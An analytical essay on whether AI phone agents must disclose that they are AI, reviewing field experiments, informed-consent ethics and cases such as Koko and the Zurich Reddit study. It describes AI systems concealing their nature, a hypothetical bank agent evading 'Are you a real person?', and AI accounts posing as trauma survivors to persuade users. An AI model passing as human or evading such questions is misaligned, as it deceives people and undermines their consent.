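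*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to collect overdue debts. The experiment covered a random tenth of the larger debts owed by borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. Each case was randomly assigned to AI or human callers from the second to the fifth day after the missed payment, and people handled all the cases from the sixth day. By day five, borrowers in the AI group had repaid about 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than those in the human group. The gap shrank to two points by day ten but was still 0.7 points a year later. Borrowers in the AI group were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment.

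The lender left its smallest debts, those with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal outstanding, to the AI almost indefinitely. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below that limit with debts just above it, which people took over by the sixth day. Borrowers on either side of the limit were similar, so a sudden difference in repayment there is probably due to the caller. The AI collected nine percentage points less after a month and about five points less after a year.

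Each borrower's first conversation with a caller suggests why. The AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter than the human callers' calls. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI they would pay, and 18 points less likely to pay that day. The comparison of promises is slightly unfair, because the AI's count includes only promises to pay the same day, while the human callers' count also includes promises to pay the next day. But borrowers who promised a person were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than borrowers who promised the AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel any moral duty to a machine.

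The experiment can't show that disclosure caused this. The AI's voice was easy to recognise as synthetic, so borrowers would have learned little from an announcement, and no group heard the same AI with a voice that passed as human. The AI also sorted each borrower's answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script, so it may simply have been bad at the job.

Choi and colleagues looked for signs that the AI did harm beyond being a less effective caller. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend, or from a less experienced human caller, also paid less at first, but they caught up within days, while borrowers first called by the AI never fully caught up. But the inexperienced callers were much more effective than the AI, so an equally ineffective person might have done the same lasting damage.

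### Hang-ups and requests for a person

More than half of the loan customers hung up after the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI, but only 5% of the AI job interviews ended because the applicant would not talk to an AI, compared with 7% that ended because of technical failures. In the debt calls, borrowers were about as likely to hang up within ten seconds on a person as on the AI, even though the AI's voice made clear that it was not human. These figures come from different countries, years and kinds of call, so the bank could not average them to predict what to expect.

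Companies' own figures can be a poor guide to the effect of disclosure. *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust* (Willing, 2025) reports a vendor's data in which callers abandoned about 4% of calls with human agents and nearly 25% of calls with disclosed AI. The calls weren't randomly assigned, and the data included no undisclosed AI for comparison, so the gap could reflect a poor AI agent or the kind of call that companies give to AI. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites a similar gap from a comparison in 2000, in which 24% of respondents broke off a survey run by an automated voice system, against 2% with a human interviewer. Those older systems followed fixed scripts and were much less capable than current agents.

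The stakes of hanging up also differ. The loan customer loses an offer she never asked for, while the applicant may lose a job, so some of the 95% who didn't object may have disliked the AI and put up with it. Jabarian and Henkel have better evidence from a third group, whom the firm let choose their interviewer, and 78% of them chose the AI. The choice was not quite neutral, because if applicants didn't answer the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and then asked which they wanted. But most of these applicants were clearly not trying to avoid an AI interviewer.

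There is less evidence on how often people ask for a human in the middle of a call. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered an experiment that measures this directly. It randomly adds a sentence explaining the benefits of using an AI to automated service calls, and records immediate hang-ups and transfers to human staff. It will be important to consider both outcomes together, because a caller who asks for a person has not abandoned the call, and a bank that counts the transfer as a failure would overstate the harm done by disclosure.

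### Candour about sensitive matters

Disclosure might help in health calls and surveys, which depend on honest answers. *AI Telephone Surveying* cites long-standing research in which people gave less biased answers to sensitive questions when no human interviewer took part. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes early evidence that most respondents are at least as comfortable with an AI as with a person, particularly on sensitive topics, but says more research is needed to confirm this.

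If people are more candid because they think nobody is judging them, an agent that passes as human loses this advantage. A patient who believes a nurse is listening may say he has taken all his pills when he hasn't. The research doesn't settle whether this explanation is right, because replacing a human interviewer with a machine changes the interview as well as what the respondent believes, and people can feel comfortable without telling the truth.

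The freight experiment seems to show the opposite. Xu, Dai and Yan found that drivers were more likely to share information with a chatbot that used human-like hesitations. But the chatbot asked questions that few drivers would be embarrassed to answer, such as where the truck was and whether it was empty. For questions about medicines, alcohol or debt, a proper test would vary only whether the agent said it was an AI, and check the answers against something like pharmacy records.

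### Wording and timing

Luo and colleagues tested disclosure at three points. According to Leeuwis, the chatbot sold almost as well as the top workers when it disclosed that it was a bot only after the customer had decided whether to buy. It did worse when it disclosed this after the conversation. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, lists disclosure after the conversation separately from disclosure after a purchase, so customers told after the conversation apparently still had a decision to make. Leeuwis advises companies to wait until after the decision.

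That advice protects sales because customers learn that the voice is an AI too late to use the information. Suppose Anna froze the account and then said, "By the way, I'm an AI." The bank would have disclosed, but the call up to the freeze would have been the same as the original. If disclosure is meant to let people take the fact into account, good sales figures don't justify disclosing late.

The freight experiment shows how much the wording of a disclosure can matter. In Xu, Dai and Yan's translation, the disclosing chatbot called itself "an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics" and then "the dispatcher". The Chinese expression is closer to "intelligent customer service", and some drivers may not have understood that they weren't talking to a person. The non-disclosing chatbot began with only a greeting, so the 11-point fall could partly reflect the extra sentence, or the words "customer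 service", which may have sounded like marketing. A better comparison would have given the non-disclosing chatbot an equally long introduction without the word "AI".

The same experiment also helps answer a question Google left open about Duplex, whether hesitations work only because they make people think they are talking to a person. Some drivers heard a chatbot that said things like "mm-hmm" and "that, uh". Without disclosure, its response rate was 7.3 percentage points higher than that of a plain chatbot that also did not disclose. With disclosure, it was 1.8 points higher than the same baseline, not a significant difference. Disclosure therefore lowered the response rate by about 5.5 points for the human-sounding chatbot, half the drop for the plain one. Even when the human-sounding chatbot disclosed, intention to accept a load was 15 points higher than with the plain chatbot. A natural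 manner can evidently help without concealment, although some of these drivers may have missed the opening line and taken the chatbot for a person.

A disclosure can also include what the AI is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policies with a text chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Some saw a label identifying it as an AI, some saw a disclosure of its intent to persuade, and some saw neither. Among those who saw no label, 98% already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Disclosing the intent to persuade did make the chatbot less persuasive.

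People on the telephone often don't know that the voice is an AI, so the basic disclosure is still useful. But Anna's customer learns nothing from "I'm an AI" about the freeze she will soon have to agree to. Asking customers whether they heard a disclosure may also be an unreliable way to check compliance, because in the text experiment nearly 30% of the people who saw no label later said they had seen one.

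*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* reports evidence that people may be less patient with delays once they know they are talking to an AI. The agents in the Spanish freight tests took more than two seconds to give a substantive answer. A caller might forgive that delay from a clerk looking something up, but not from a computer. Some of what looks like dislike of AI may therefore be dislike of waiting, which a faster agent would reduce.

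### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Setting | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Loan sales by phone | Disclosure at different times, silence, and human workers | Purchases fell 79.7% with up-front disclosure |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma on a computer | True and false information about human and bot partners | Disclosure removed the bots' advantage in cooperation |
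| Xu, Dai and Yan | Offers of freight by phone | Disclosure and hesitations, separately and together | Responses fell 11 points with disclosure, intention to accept did not |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Job interviews, mostly by phone | Disclosed AI, human recruiters, and a choice between them | The AI's interviews led to 12% more offers |
| Choi and colleagues | Debt collection by phone | Recognisable AI and human callers | The AI group had repaid 12 points less by day five |
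| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Text chat about policies | An AI label, a disclosure of intent, and no disclosure | Disclosure of intent reduced persuasion |

Much of the pattern is consistent with people putting up with an AI when they want what it is offering. A job applicant wants the interview and a driver wants a load, but a borrower who has missed a payment doesn't want the call, and the loan customers had not asked for one. Anna's call is harder to classify because the customer wants to keep her money but has only the caller's word that it is in danger. Disclosure might make her suspect fraud.

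Familiarity with AI probably matters too. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure reduced sales less among customers who had experience with AI. Most of the job applicants were between 20 and 30, and those who answered a survey generally expected AI to benefit them. Many more people have used AI now than in 2019, so an 80% fall is a poor forecast for 2026. But a 74-year-old who has never used a chatbot may still react more like the loan customers than the applicants.

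The quality of the agent only partly explains these results. The crude debt collector did badly, and the interviewer, which used a large language model, did well. But the loan chatbot was as good as the company's best workers until it disclosed that it was an AI, and then it lost most of its sales. A better voice agent would probably lose fewer people to delays and mistakes, but it might still lose those who object to AI itself.

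It may also help if people know they can reach a human. The interviewer told applicants that a person would make the decision, and the freight chatbot said that a person would discuss the price. In the debt experiment, most of the gap closed when human callers took over. None of these experiments varied the offer of a human on its own, so its effect is only a reasonable guess.

All these explanations rest on comparisons between studies that differ in many ways. The two phone experiments that varied disclosure used chatbots that predate current voice agents. Nobody can say with much confidence how many people would hang up on a bank's fraud call or a hospital's follow-up call until someone randomises disclosure in such calls with a current agent.

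### A worked example with 1,000 health calls

In one variant of the case, a hospital's agent calls newly discharged patients about symptoms and medicines. Trials give some idea of how often similar calls connect or are completed. In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a trial of 82 patients with an irregular heartbeat, patients completed 226 of 338 AI calls (66.9%). In *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, only 49.5% of 5,498 attempted calls connected. Neither figure measures the effect of disclosure.

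**The numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose that 1,000 patients answer the phone. If the agent doesn't disclose that it is an AI, 700 complete the call. If it discloses this at the start, 600 do, and all of them would also have completed the call without the disclosure. Of the 100 patients who complete the call only when the agent doesn't disclose, 60 ask for a nurse when told and 40 hang up. If the hospital has nurses available, they complete the call with 50 of the 60.

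| Invented outcome per 1,000 answered calls | Silence | Disclosure, no nurse | Disclosure, nurse available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient completes the call with the AI | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| Patient completes the call with a nurse | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Patient doesn't complete the call | 300 | 400 | 350 |
| Patients who admit missing doses, if 10% do in every completed call | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Patients who admit missing doses, if 12% do to a disclosed AI and 10% otherwise | 70 | 72 | 77 |

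If disclosure does not affect candour, the hospital finds ten more patients who are missing doses when it doesn't disclose that the voice is an AI than when it discloses without having a nurse available. That gain matters because any of the ten could be in danger. When disclosure comes with an available nurse, the gain falls to five, so half of the apparent gain from not disclosing was due to the hospital having nobody for patients to talk to.

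The last row shows how little candour would have to improve to reverse the result. Without a nurse, disclosure finds as many patients as silence when

600 × c = 700 × 0.10

where c is the share of patients who admit to a disclosed AI that they are missing doses. This gives c ≈ 11.7%. With nurses available, 10.8% would be enough. Nobody knows whether disclosure raises candour by that much, or at all. But a hospital that measured only completion would never find out, and it would choose silence in every case.

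Of the 700 patients who complete the call without disclosure, 100, or one in seven, would not have gone on if they had known the voice was an AI. The hospital counts them as successes and cannot tell which ones they are. On these numbers, 60 of the 100 would gladly have talked to a nurse, so most of them are not refusing care. The table also leaves out any loss of trust in the hospital if they find out later.

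### Whether disclosure costs people useful help

The example supports a serious objection to up-front disclosure. Some people who hang up will lose something they needed, and they may hang up because they underestimate the AI. The loan customers thought the chatbot less knowledgeable once they knew it was an AI, although it sold as well as the best workers on calls where it did not disclose this. A patient who makes the same mistake about a competent medical agent might miss a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. On this view, the hospital protects him from his own prejudice by not telling him the caller is an AI. Customers may also benefit more widely, since Luo argued in the INFORMS press release that chatbots can lower prices by saving money on labour.

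If 100 patients would act differently on learning that the caller is an AI, that fact matters to them, and it is material because it is likely to affect what people decide. A company can hardly argue that disclosure would ruin its sales and also that customers don't care who is calling. If disclosure changes nobody's decision, the deployer loses little more than a few seconds per call.

This reply is good, but it proves less than it seems to. Some people hang up because any extra sentence annoys them, or because an automated greeting sounds like a sales call. The freight experiment could not rule out these causes because its opening lines were uneven. Unless researchers exclude them, changed behaviour is not evidence that people care whether the voice is an AI. Even then, it doesn't show that people have good reasons for caring, or that a deployer must always put their choice before their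 health.

But even if patients hang up for a bad reason, that is a weak argument for not telling them the voice is an AI. Patients also turn down competent doctors for poor reasons, and hospitals normally respond by explaining or by finding another doctor. The agent could say that it is an AI, that a nurse reads every answer, and that the patient can speak to a nurse now. If the patient wrongly thinks that AI calls involve no humans, this corrects him. If the agent doesn't disclose that it is an AI, he keeps that belief and also wrongly believes he is talking to a person.

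The objection to disclosure is weakest when silence mainly benefits the deployer. An extra loan sale benefits the lender, but it isn't clear that the customer is worse off without the loan. The objection is stronger for an urgent medical warning, where a missed call could lead to a death and there may be no nurse free to ring back. Even then, the hospital would need to show that disclosure makes patients hang up and that a better opening line wouldn't keep them on the call.

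Anna's call falls somewhere between these. If the customer hangs up, the suspicious payment might go through. But if she then calls the number on the back of her card, she reaches the bank without trusting a stranger's voice, and the bank can still freeze the account.

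## Whether consent is valid when the AI is not disclosed

The customer's consent to Anna's requests matters because it permits actions that would otherwise wrong her. If a stranger collected her details or froze her account without asking, she could rightly complain. The objection to the bank's silence is that her consent wasn't valid, because she didn't know that an AI was asking. This moral objection is separate from the question of any legal consent a company may need before it places or records an automated call.

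Research ethics has detailed rules for testing this objection, because psychologists and doctors sometimes need to withhold information from participants and have had to work out when doing so is acceptable.

### What informed consent requires

In the Belmont Report of 1979, a US national commission derived informed consent from the basic principle of respect for persons. It considered it disrespectful to withhold information that someone needs for a considered judgment without a compelling reason. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces the report in *Read the Belmont Report*.

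Consent on this account has three elements. The researcher has to give people adequate information, they have to understand it, and they have to agree freely, without threats or undue influence. A disclosure duty deals mainly with the first, which can be met without the other two. Anna might disclose that it is an AI, but so quickly that the customer doesn't understand. Or Anna might disclose this clearly and then warn the customer that her savings will be gone unless she agrees at once. She would understand that the voice is an AI, but the pressure may still make her agreement less than free.

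The commission also considered how much people need to know. It rejected what practitioners usually tell people as a standard, because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. The test in malpractice law was what reasonable people would wish to know before deciding about their care. The commission thought this too weak for research, since a volunteer takes risks she doesn't need to take and may want to know more about them than a patient would.

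The Common Rule, the policy that US federal departments share for research on people, applies a reasonable-person standard. Under section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), researchers must give prospective participants the information "that a reasonable person would want to have" in order to decide, and a chance to discuss it. The section also lists specific items, including the study's purpose, its procedures, the foreseeable risks, the alternatives and whom to contact with questions. It does not list whether the interviewer is human, presumably because the drafters never thought of it. The use of an undisclosed AI would therefore have to be judged under the general standard.

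### When researchers may leave something out

Some studies would fail if participants knew everything about them. The Belmont Report allows incomplete disclosure only if it is truly necessary to the research, leaves no more than minimal risks undisclosed, and comes with a plan for telling participants afterwards where appropriate. Researchers must never hide risks to get people to cooperate, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully. The report also warns against confusing disclosure that would ruin a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience the investigator.

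The Common Rule gives the decision to an institutional review board, a committee that reviews an institution's research on people. The board can waive consent altogether if it finds that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in a form that doesn't identify people;
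4. the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare; and
5. participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines "minimal risk" as likely harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A board that makes the same five findings can instead approve a consent form that omits particular items. But the form must still contain what a reasonable person would want to know, because a board can drop this requirement only by waiving consent entirely.

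Some harmless studies are exempt from most of these rules. Section 46.104(d)(3) covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as having adults play an online game or solve puzzles with noise in the background. These must be brief, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. Participants must agree beforehand, and the study must meet conditions that protect their data. If researchers mislead participants about the nature or purpose of the study, the exemption applies only if participants agreed in advance to be unaware of it or misled about it. Under the University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance*, a study without that agreement needs a stricter level of review.

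Psychologists also have their own rule, standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code. According to Radford University's *Deception in Research* (2024), psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's significant prospective value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must also explain the deception as early as is feasible, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

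This explanation, called debriefing, corrects the participant's false belief and gives her some control over what happens next, but it cannot make her earlier agreement informed.

Authorised deception tries to solve that problem by giving part of the explanation at the start. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, proposed telling people before they enrol that a study uses deception, and called their agreement "second order consent". Texas A&M University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure Guidance* (2024) recommends this to uphold participants' autonomy. In an article on research ethics, Davis discusses Wendler's later work with the bioethicist Franklin Miller and gives the example of placebo trials. Patients in these trials have agreed not to know whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo, whereas Anna's customer has made no such agreement.

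### The argument against silence

Applied to telephone calls, the case against silence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person validly consents to what a caller asks only if she knows the material facts, meaning those likely to affect her decision.
2. That the caller is an AI is a material fact.
3. A deployer that stays silent withholds this fact from anyone who takes its agent for human.
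4. So the consent of anyone who makes that mistake is defective.

The first premise is too strong. Suppose the customer agrees to the freeze because she has forgotten that her rent is due tomorrow. The due date is a material fact, but few people would conclude that the bank froze her account without consent. In *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty describes two ways to explain when a false belief invalidates consent. On a "duty-first" view, consent fails when the person asking for it has broken a duty to disclose something or not to deceive. On an "awareness-first" view, consent fails when the person giving it lacks some essential knowledge, for whatever reason.

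A duty-first view gets the rent case right, since the bank had no duty to remind her. But the view makes the argument circular when used to prove that the bank must disclose the AI. Her consent would be defective because the bank broke a disclosure duty, and the bank would have that duty because her consent was defective. An awareness-first view avoids this circularity, but if knowing about the AI is essential, the bank lacks her consent even if it wrote to her about its AI caller and she never opened the letter. Dougherty suggests that awareness-first theorists can soften this result by making blame depend on what the other party knew. A bank that wrote to her would then be less to blame than one that chose a human-sounding voice and told her nothing.

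The duty-first version can still work if something other than consent supports the duty. The bank knows that Anna is an AI, the customer can't easily find out, and the bank could say so in one sentence. This looks like a reasonable basis for a duty to disclose, but the argument rests on fairness, and appealing to consent adds less than it first seems to.

### Whether being an AI is a deal-breaker

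The most demanding defence of the second premise, that being an AI is a material fact, comes from an argument about sex. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty (2013) argued that someone who is deceived into sex by a lie about a "deal-breaker" has not validly consented, even if the lie was about something as ordinary as a job. A deal-breaker is a feature that makes a person unwilling to go ahead, all things considered, rather than one they merely dislike.

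Dougherty builds this on general claims about rights, and some of his examples aren't about sex. In one, you let a friend dye your hair chestnut brown, and the friend knowingly uses pink. In another, Aisha, who knows you loathe Chihuahuas, tells you that her Chihuahua is a Great Dane and gets your permission to bring it into your flat. You agreed to let in a Great Dane, so Aisha can't defend herself by pointing out that you agreed to let in a dog.

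Many people think deception invalidates consent only when it concerns a core feature of an arrangement, not a peripheral one. Dougherty objects that this lets someone else decide which reasons are good enough, when the choice belongs to the person whose rights are at stake. On his view, if a customer would never discuss her money with a machine, she doesn't have to justify that, and the bank couldn't defend its silence by saying that a sensible customer wouldn't mind talking to an AI.

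That makes the use of an AI a deal-breaker for some customers but not others. In the telephone experiments, some people hung up after disclosure, which suggests that it was a deal-breaker for them, though Dougherty treats what someone would have done with full knowledge as only a rough guide. A customer who would have preferred a person but would still have agreed to the freeze was not deceived about a deal-breaker. She may still have wanted to know, which is all that the reasonable-person standard in the Common Rule requires.

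It also matters when the deception makes a difference. Dougherty considers someone who pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation that eventually leads to sex. The lie doesn't invalidate the stranger's consent if, by the time of consenting, the truth about the umbrella would have made no difference. Similarly, a customer might have hung up on an AI in the first five seconds, but after hearing about the suspicious payment she might want the freeze whether a human or an AI offers it. Not disclosing the AI kept her on the line, but that doesn't mean it invalidated her consent to the freeze.

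### What the customer agreed to

The bank can also reply that people consent to a transaction, not to the kind of speaker who proposes it. The customer agreed to a freeze on her account and got one. Aisha brought in a different dog from the one she had described, but the freeze is the same whether a person or an AI asks for it.

Anglo-American law has a similar distinction, mainly in cases about sex. "Fraud in the factum" misrepresents the act itself, as when someone disguises sex as a medical procedure. "Fraud in the inducement" misrepresents something else that leads a person to agree. In criminal law, typically only the first makes sex non-consensual. Critics object that there is no principled way to decide what belongs to the act, as Dougherty notes, and that other areas of law give the distinction no such weight. For example, a property deal obtained through a false inducement is typically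 void.

The public largely agrees with the bank. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers gave Americans more than two dozen scenarios about sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. Large majorities thought that people who were tricked into accepting an offer they would otherwise have refused had still given valid consent. They did not think this about people who were coerced, so they weren't treating every "yes" as consent. Their judgments roughly followed the legal distinction between lies about the activity itself and lies about something tangential. Sommers points out that surveys can't settle what is morally right. Her respondents' view also conflicts with the standard view in law and philosophy that deception about material facts invalidates consent.

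The bank's reply works against examples of impersonation. Sommers mentions a busybody who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader and is therefore a trespasser. The householder cared who was asking because a meter reader has a legitimate reason to come in and the busybody has none. But Anna is calling for the bank and has its authority to offer the freeze. The customer wrongly believes that a human is calling but is right that the caller has the bank's authority, which is what makes the request legitimate.

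The reply is weaker when applied to the personal details the customer shares. When she answers Anna's questions, the conversation is part of what she has agreed to, and so is who she is talking to. This is clearer in the hospital variant. A patient who describes his bowel trouble to someone he takes for a nurse has agreed to tell a nurse. He might have told an AI just as readily, or more so, but nobody gave him the choice.

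It also fails if the customer takes the human voice as evidence that a trained person has looked at the payment and judged it suspicious. If software flagged the payment and no person checked it, she is mistaken about the grounds for the freeze, which is a better reason to question her consent than a mistake about Anna's voice. Disclosing that Anna is an AI wouldn't fully correct this mistake, because a human analyst might have reviewed the payment before Anna rang. The bank would have to tell her who, if anyone, had checked it.

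Philosophers have also attacked Dougherty's view. Manson, in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex* (2017), argues that Dougherty's objections to rival theories and his positive arguments both fail. Jubb, in *Consent and Deception*, defends the ordinary view that some deceptions are more serious than others and that deception need not seriously undermine consent. Lazenby and Gabriel, in *Permissible Secrets* (2017), offer a rival account of the information that consent requires. As Dougherty summarises it, a deceiver lacks valid consent only if the deception breaches a duty of disclosure, which brings back the duty-first problem. Another reply is that our rights are fairly coarse. The customer has a right not to have her account frozen without her permission, but perhaps no further right not to be asked for that permission by an AI.

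Brown accepts for the sake of argument that consent explains what is wrong with sexual deception, but still allows that some deceptions are worse than others. The same seems true of telephone calls. Even Dougherty holds that the seriousness of violating a right depends on how much we value control over the matter, and we value control over a temporary freeze less than control over our bodies. So the customer's consent could be defective without the bank having done anything comparable to the sexual deception in Dougherty's well-known cases.

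The third premise, that silence withholds the fact, is easy to accept if it means only that the bank knew and didn't tell the customer. But Dougherty's deal-breaker argument requires more than that, because it concerns deception, which he defines as intentional. It therefore doesn't clearly apply to a bank that never thought about disclosure. The case is easiest to judge when the customer asks, "Are you a real person?" Her question shows that the fact matters to her, and Anna's evasion keeps her from acting on it.

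If these arguments are right, failing to disclose an AI doesn't always invalidate consent. Most customers who want a suspicious payment stopped have probably consented to the freeze. The case against valid consent is much stronger for the minority who would have refused an AI, and the bank can't identify them without telling every customer that the voice is an AI.

### Koko and the co-written messages

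An early dispute over consent and undisclosed AI concerned written messages rather than calls. Koko is a nonprofit service where people ask for emotional support and other users reply. On 6 January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to support about 4,000 people. In the thread, quoted in New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, he wrote that humans supervised the AI in a "co-pilot" arrangement for about 30,000 messages.

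Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) reported that messages the AI composed under supervision got significantly higher ratings than those people wrote alone. Response times fell to well under a minute. But Morris also wrote that the support "didn't work" once users learned that the messages came from an AI, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*. "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty," he explained.

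Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on people in distress without telling them. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that the company hadn't informed the recipients. But in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, Art Caplan, the founding head of medical ethics at NYU's medical school, said it was unclear whether users had known or consented, and called it "highly unethical" if they hadn't. He thought using AI with people who have mental health problems required their clear consent, review by an independent committee, privacy protection and a notice that the technology was experimental.

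Morris replied that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge, but admitted that his first tweet could have been clearer. He told Gizmodo that the person offering help could ask "Koko Bot" to draft a reply and then edit, send or reject it. He also said that Koko explained this arrangement when people joined and that the replies carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The company ended the test after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile". Morris believed the test was exempt from informed consent requirements.

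If every message carried the "Koko Bot" label, it is odd that the support stopped working when users "learned" about the machine. Perhaps some of them hadn't read the label or hadn't understood it. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* notes that the peer-support service was known as Kokobot, so a user could easily have thought "Koko Bot" meant the system that delivered the message. Koko may have given users the information without their understanding it. The same could happen with a bank whose agent opens with "This is Anna, your digital assistant".

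In Koko's favour, and unlike with Anna, a human helper chose whether to send each reply, so a user who thought a person was trying to help was right. But users had turned to Koko for another person's sympathy, which a bank customer is less likely to want from the fraud team. Many Koko users probably wanted the words themselves to come from a person.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich case involved much more than a failure to disclose the AI. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* recounts that between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers there used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. They wanted to measure whether AI could change people's minds. They reviewed the comments before posting them, to keep out anything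 harmful or unethical.

The accounts posted more than a thousand comments. Some posed as people such as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers eventually emailed the forum's moderators. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, according to the message quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators told the community on 26 April 2025.

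The researchers also cited their ethics committee, which they said had approved the approach and accepted that "prior consent was impractical" (The Washington Post, 2025). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval, although the principal investigator had received a warning. The university then promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such studies. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

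Outside the university, almost nobody defended the experiment. The moderators told members that people don't come to the forum to discuss their views with AI "or to be experimented upon". They also disputed that the study was necessary, because OpenAI had used data from the same forum without experimenting on people who hadn't consented (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and said the company was considering legal action (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Even the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for the freedom to study technology companies, said there was "no question" the experiment was unethical (Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, *A Case For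 Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*).

Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, was more open to such research. She told The Post that high social value can justify deception in research, but that researchers should engage with the communities they plan to study. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators first, or used authorised deception by recruiting people who agreed to debate with accounts that might not be human. Those participants would have been more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, so the results would have been less realistic. The researchers and their critics mainly disagree about whether this makes prior consent impracticable or only inconvenient.

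The American rules didn't necessarily bind a Swiss university, but they help show what went wrong. Under standard 8.07, the team should have explained the deception to participants by the time it finished collecting data in March. Most users learned of it a month later from the moderators. The study is also hard to call harmless, because one account posed as a survivor of sexual assault, and a real survivor might have confided in it.

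Anna's call is milder than the r/changemyview case because Anna has no invented past and the bank has no rule that every caller must be human. The subreddit's ban on AI comments gave users a specific reason to believe they were arguing with people. But those users risked only wasted time, distress or a changed opinion, while Anna's customer may lose access to her money.

### Anna before an ethics board

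If a review board had to approve the bank's and the hospital's decisions not to disclose the AI, as if the calls were research, it would first consider whether the risk is minimal. Fraud checks are a normal part of having a bank account, but a mistaken freeze could make the customer's rent payment bounce, and a careful board might consider that more than minimal. The hospital would have more trouble meeting this standard. A newly discharged patient who thinks a nurse has heard about his chest pain may wait for her to act when he should be calling an ambulance. Disclosing the AI would reduce this danger but not remove it.

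Neither caller could easily show that the work is impracticable without the waiver. Anna can ask about a payment after disclosing that it is an AI, and a hospital can offer a nurse to patients who object. Some people would hang up, but the Belmont Report distinguishes inconvenience from impossibility. If the bank does not disclose the AI because customers are more likely to cooperate with a person, it also conflicts with Davis's condition that researchers must not use deception to elicit cooperation.

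The one exception is research that requires leaving disclosure out of some calls. A hospital would have to do this to learn how many patients disclosure drives away. It could ask patients at discharge to agree that some follow-up calls may come from an AI and that it won't always tell them which. Such a study could supply the missing evidence on disclosure in health calls without taking anyone by surprise, although patients warned this way might listen more suspiciously than others.

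The condition about identifiable information is easy to meet, because the bank has to know whose account it is freezing and the hospital has to know whose symptoms it is recording. That need justifies using people's names and records, but not hiding the AI.

The board would also have to find that not disclosing the AI doesn't adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Their welfare may well be unharmed, or even improved if the call stops a fraud. But the condition can't settle whether they have a right to know they are talking to an AI, which is the matter in dispute. A board would refuse the waiver if it thought they had that right, and would otherwise treat the condition as met.

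Telling people afterwards is the easiest condition to meet. Anna could disclose at the end of the call, and the bank could follow up with a text explaining how to reach a person and lift the freeze. That would be much better than nothing, because a freeze is reversible. A patient can't take back what he has said in the same way, though the hospital could offer to have a nurse go over his answers with him. In the original call, the bank doesn't meet even this condition, because it tells the customer nothing afterwards.

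Anna's evasion when the customer asks would be unacceptable even if the board approved everything else, because researchers who have permission to conceal things must still answer direct questions about the research truthfully.

### Where the comparison with research breaks down

A bank's fraud call isn't research, because the bank is trying to deal with a customer's payment. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and it covers only studies that a federal department conducts, supports or has brought under its regulation. A bank whose call fails the waiver conditions therefore breaks no rule of research ethics.

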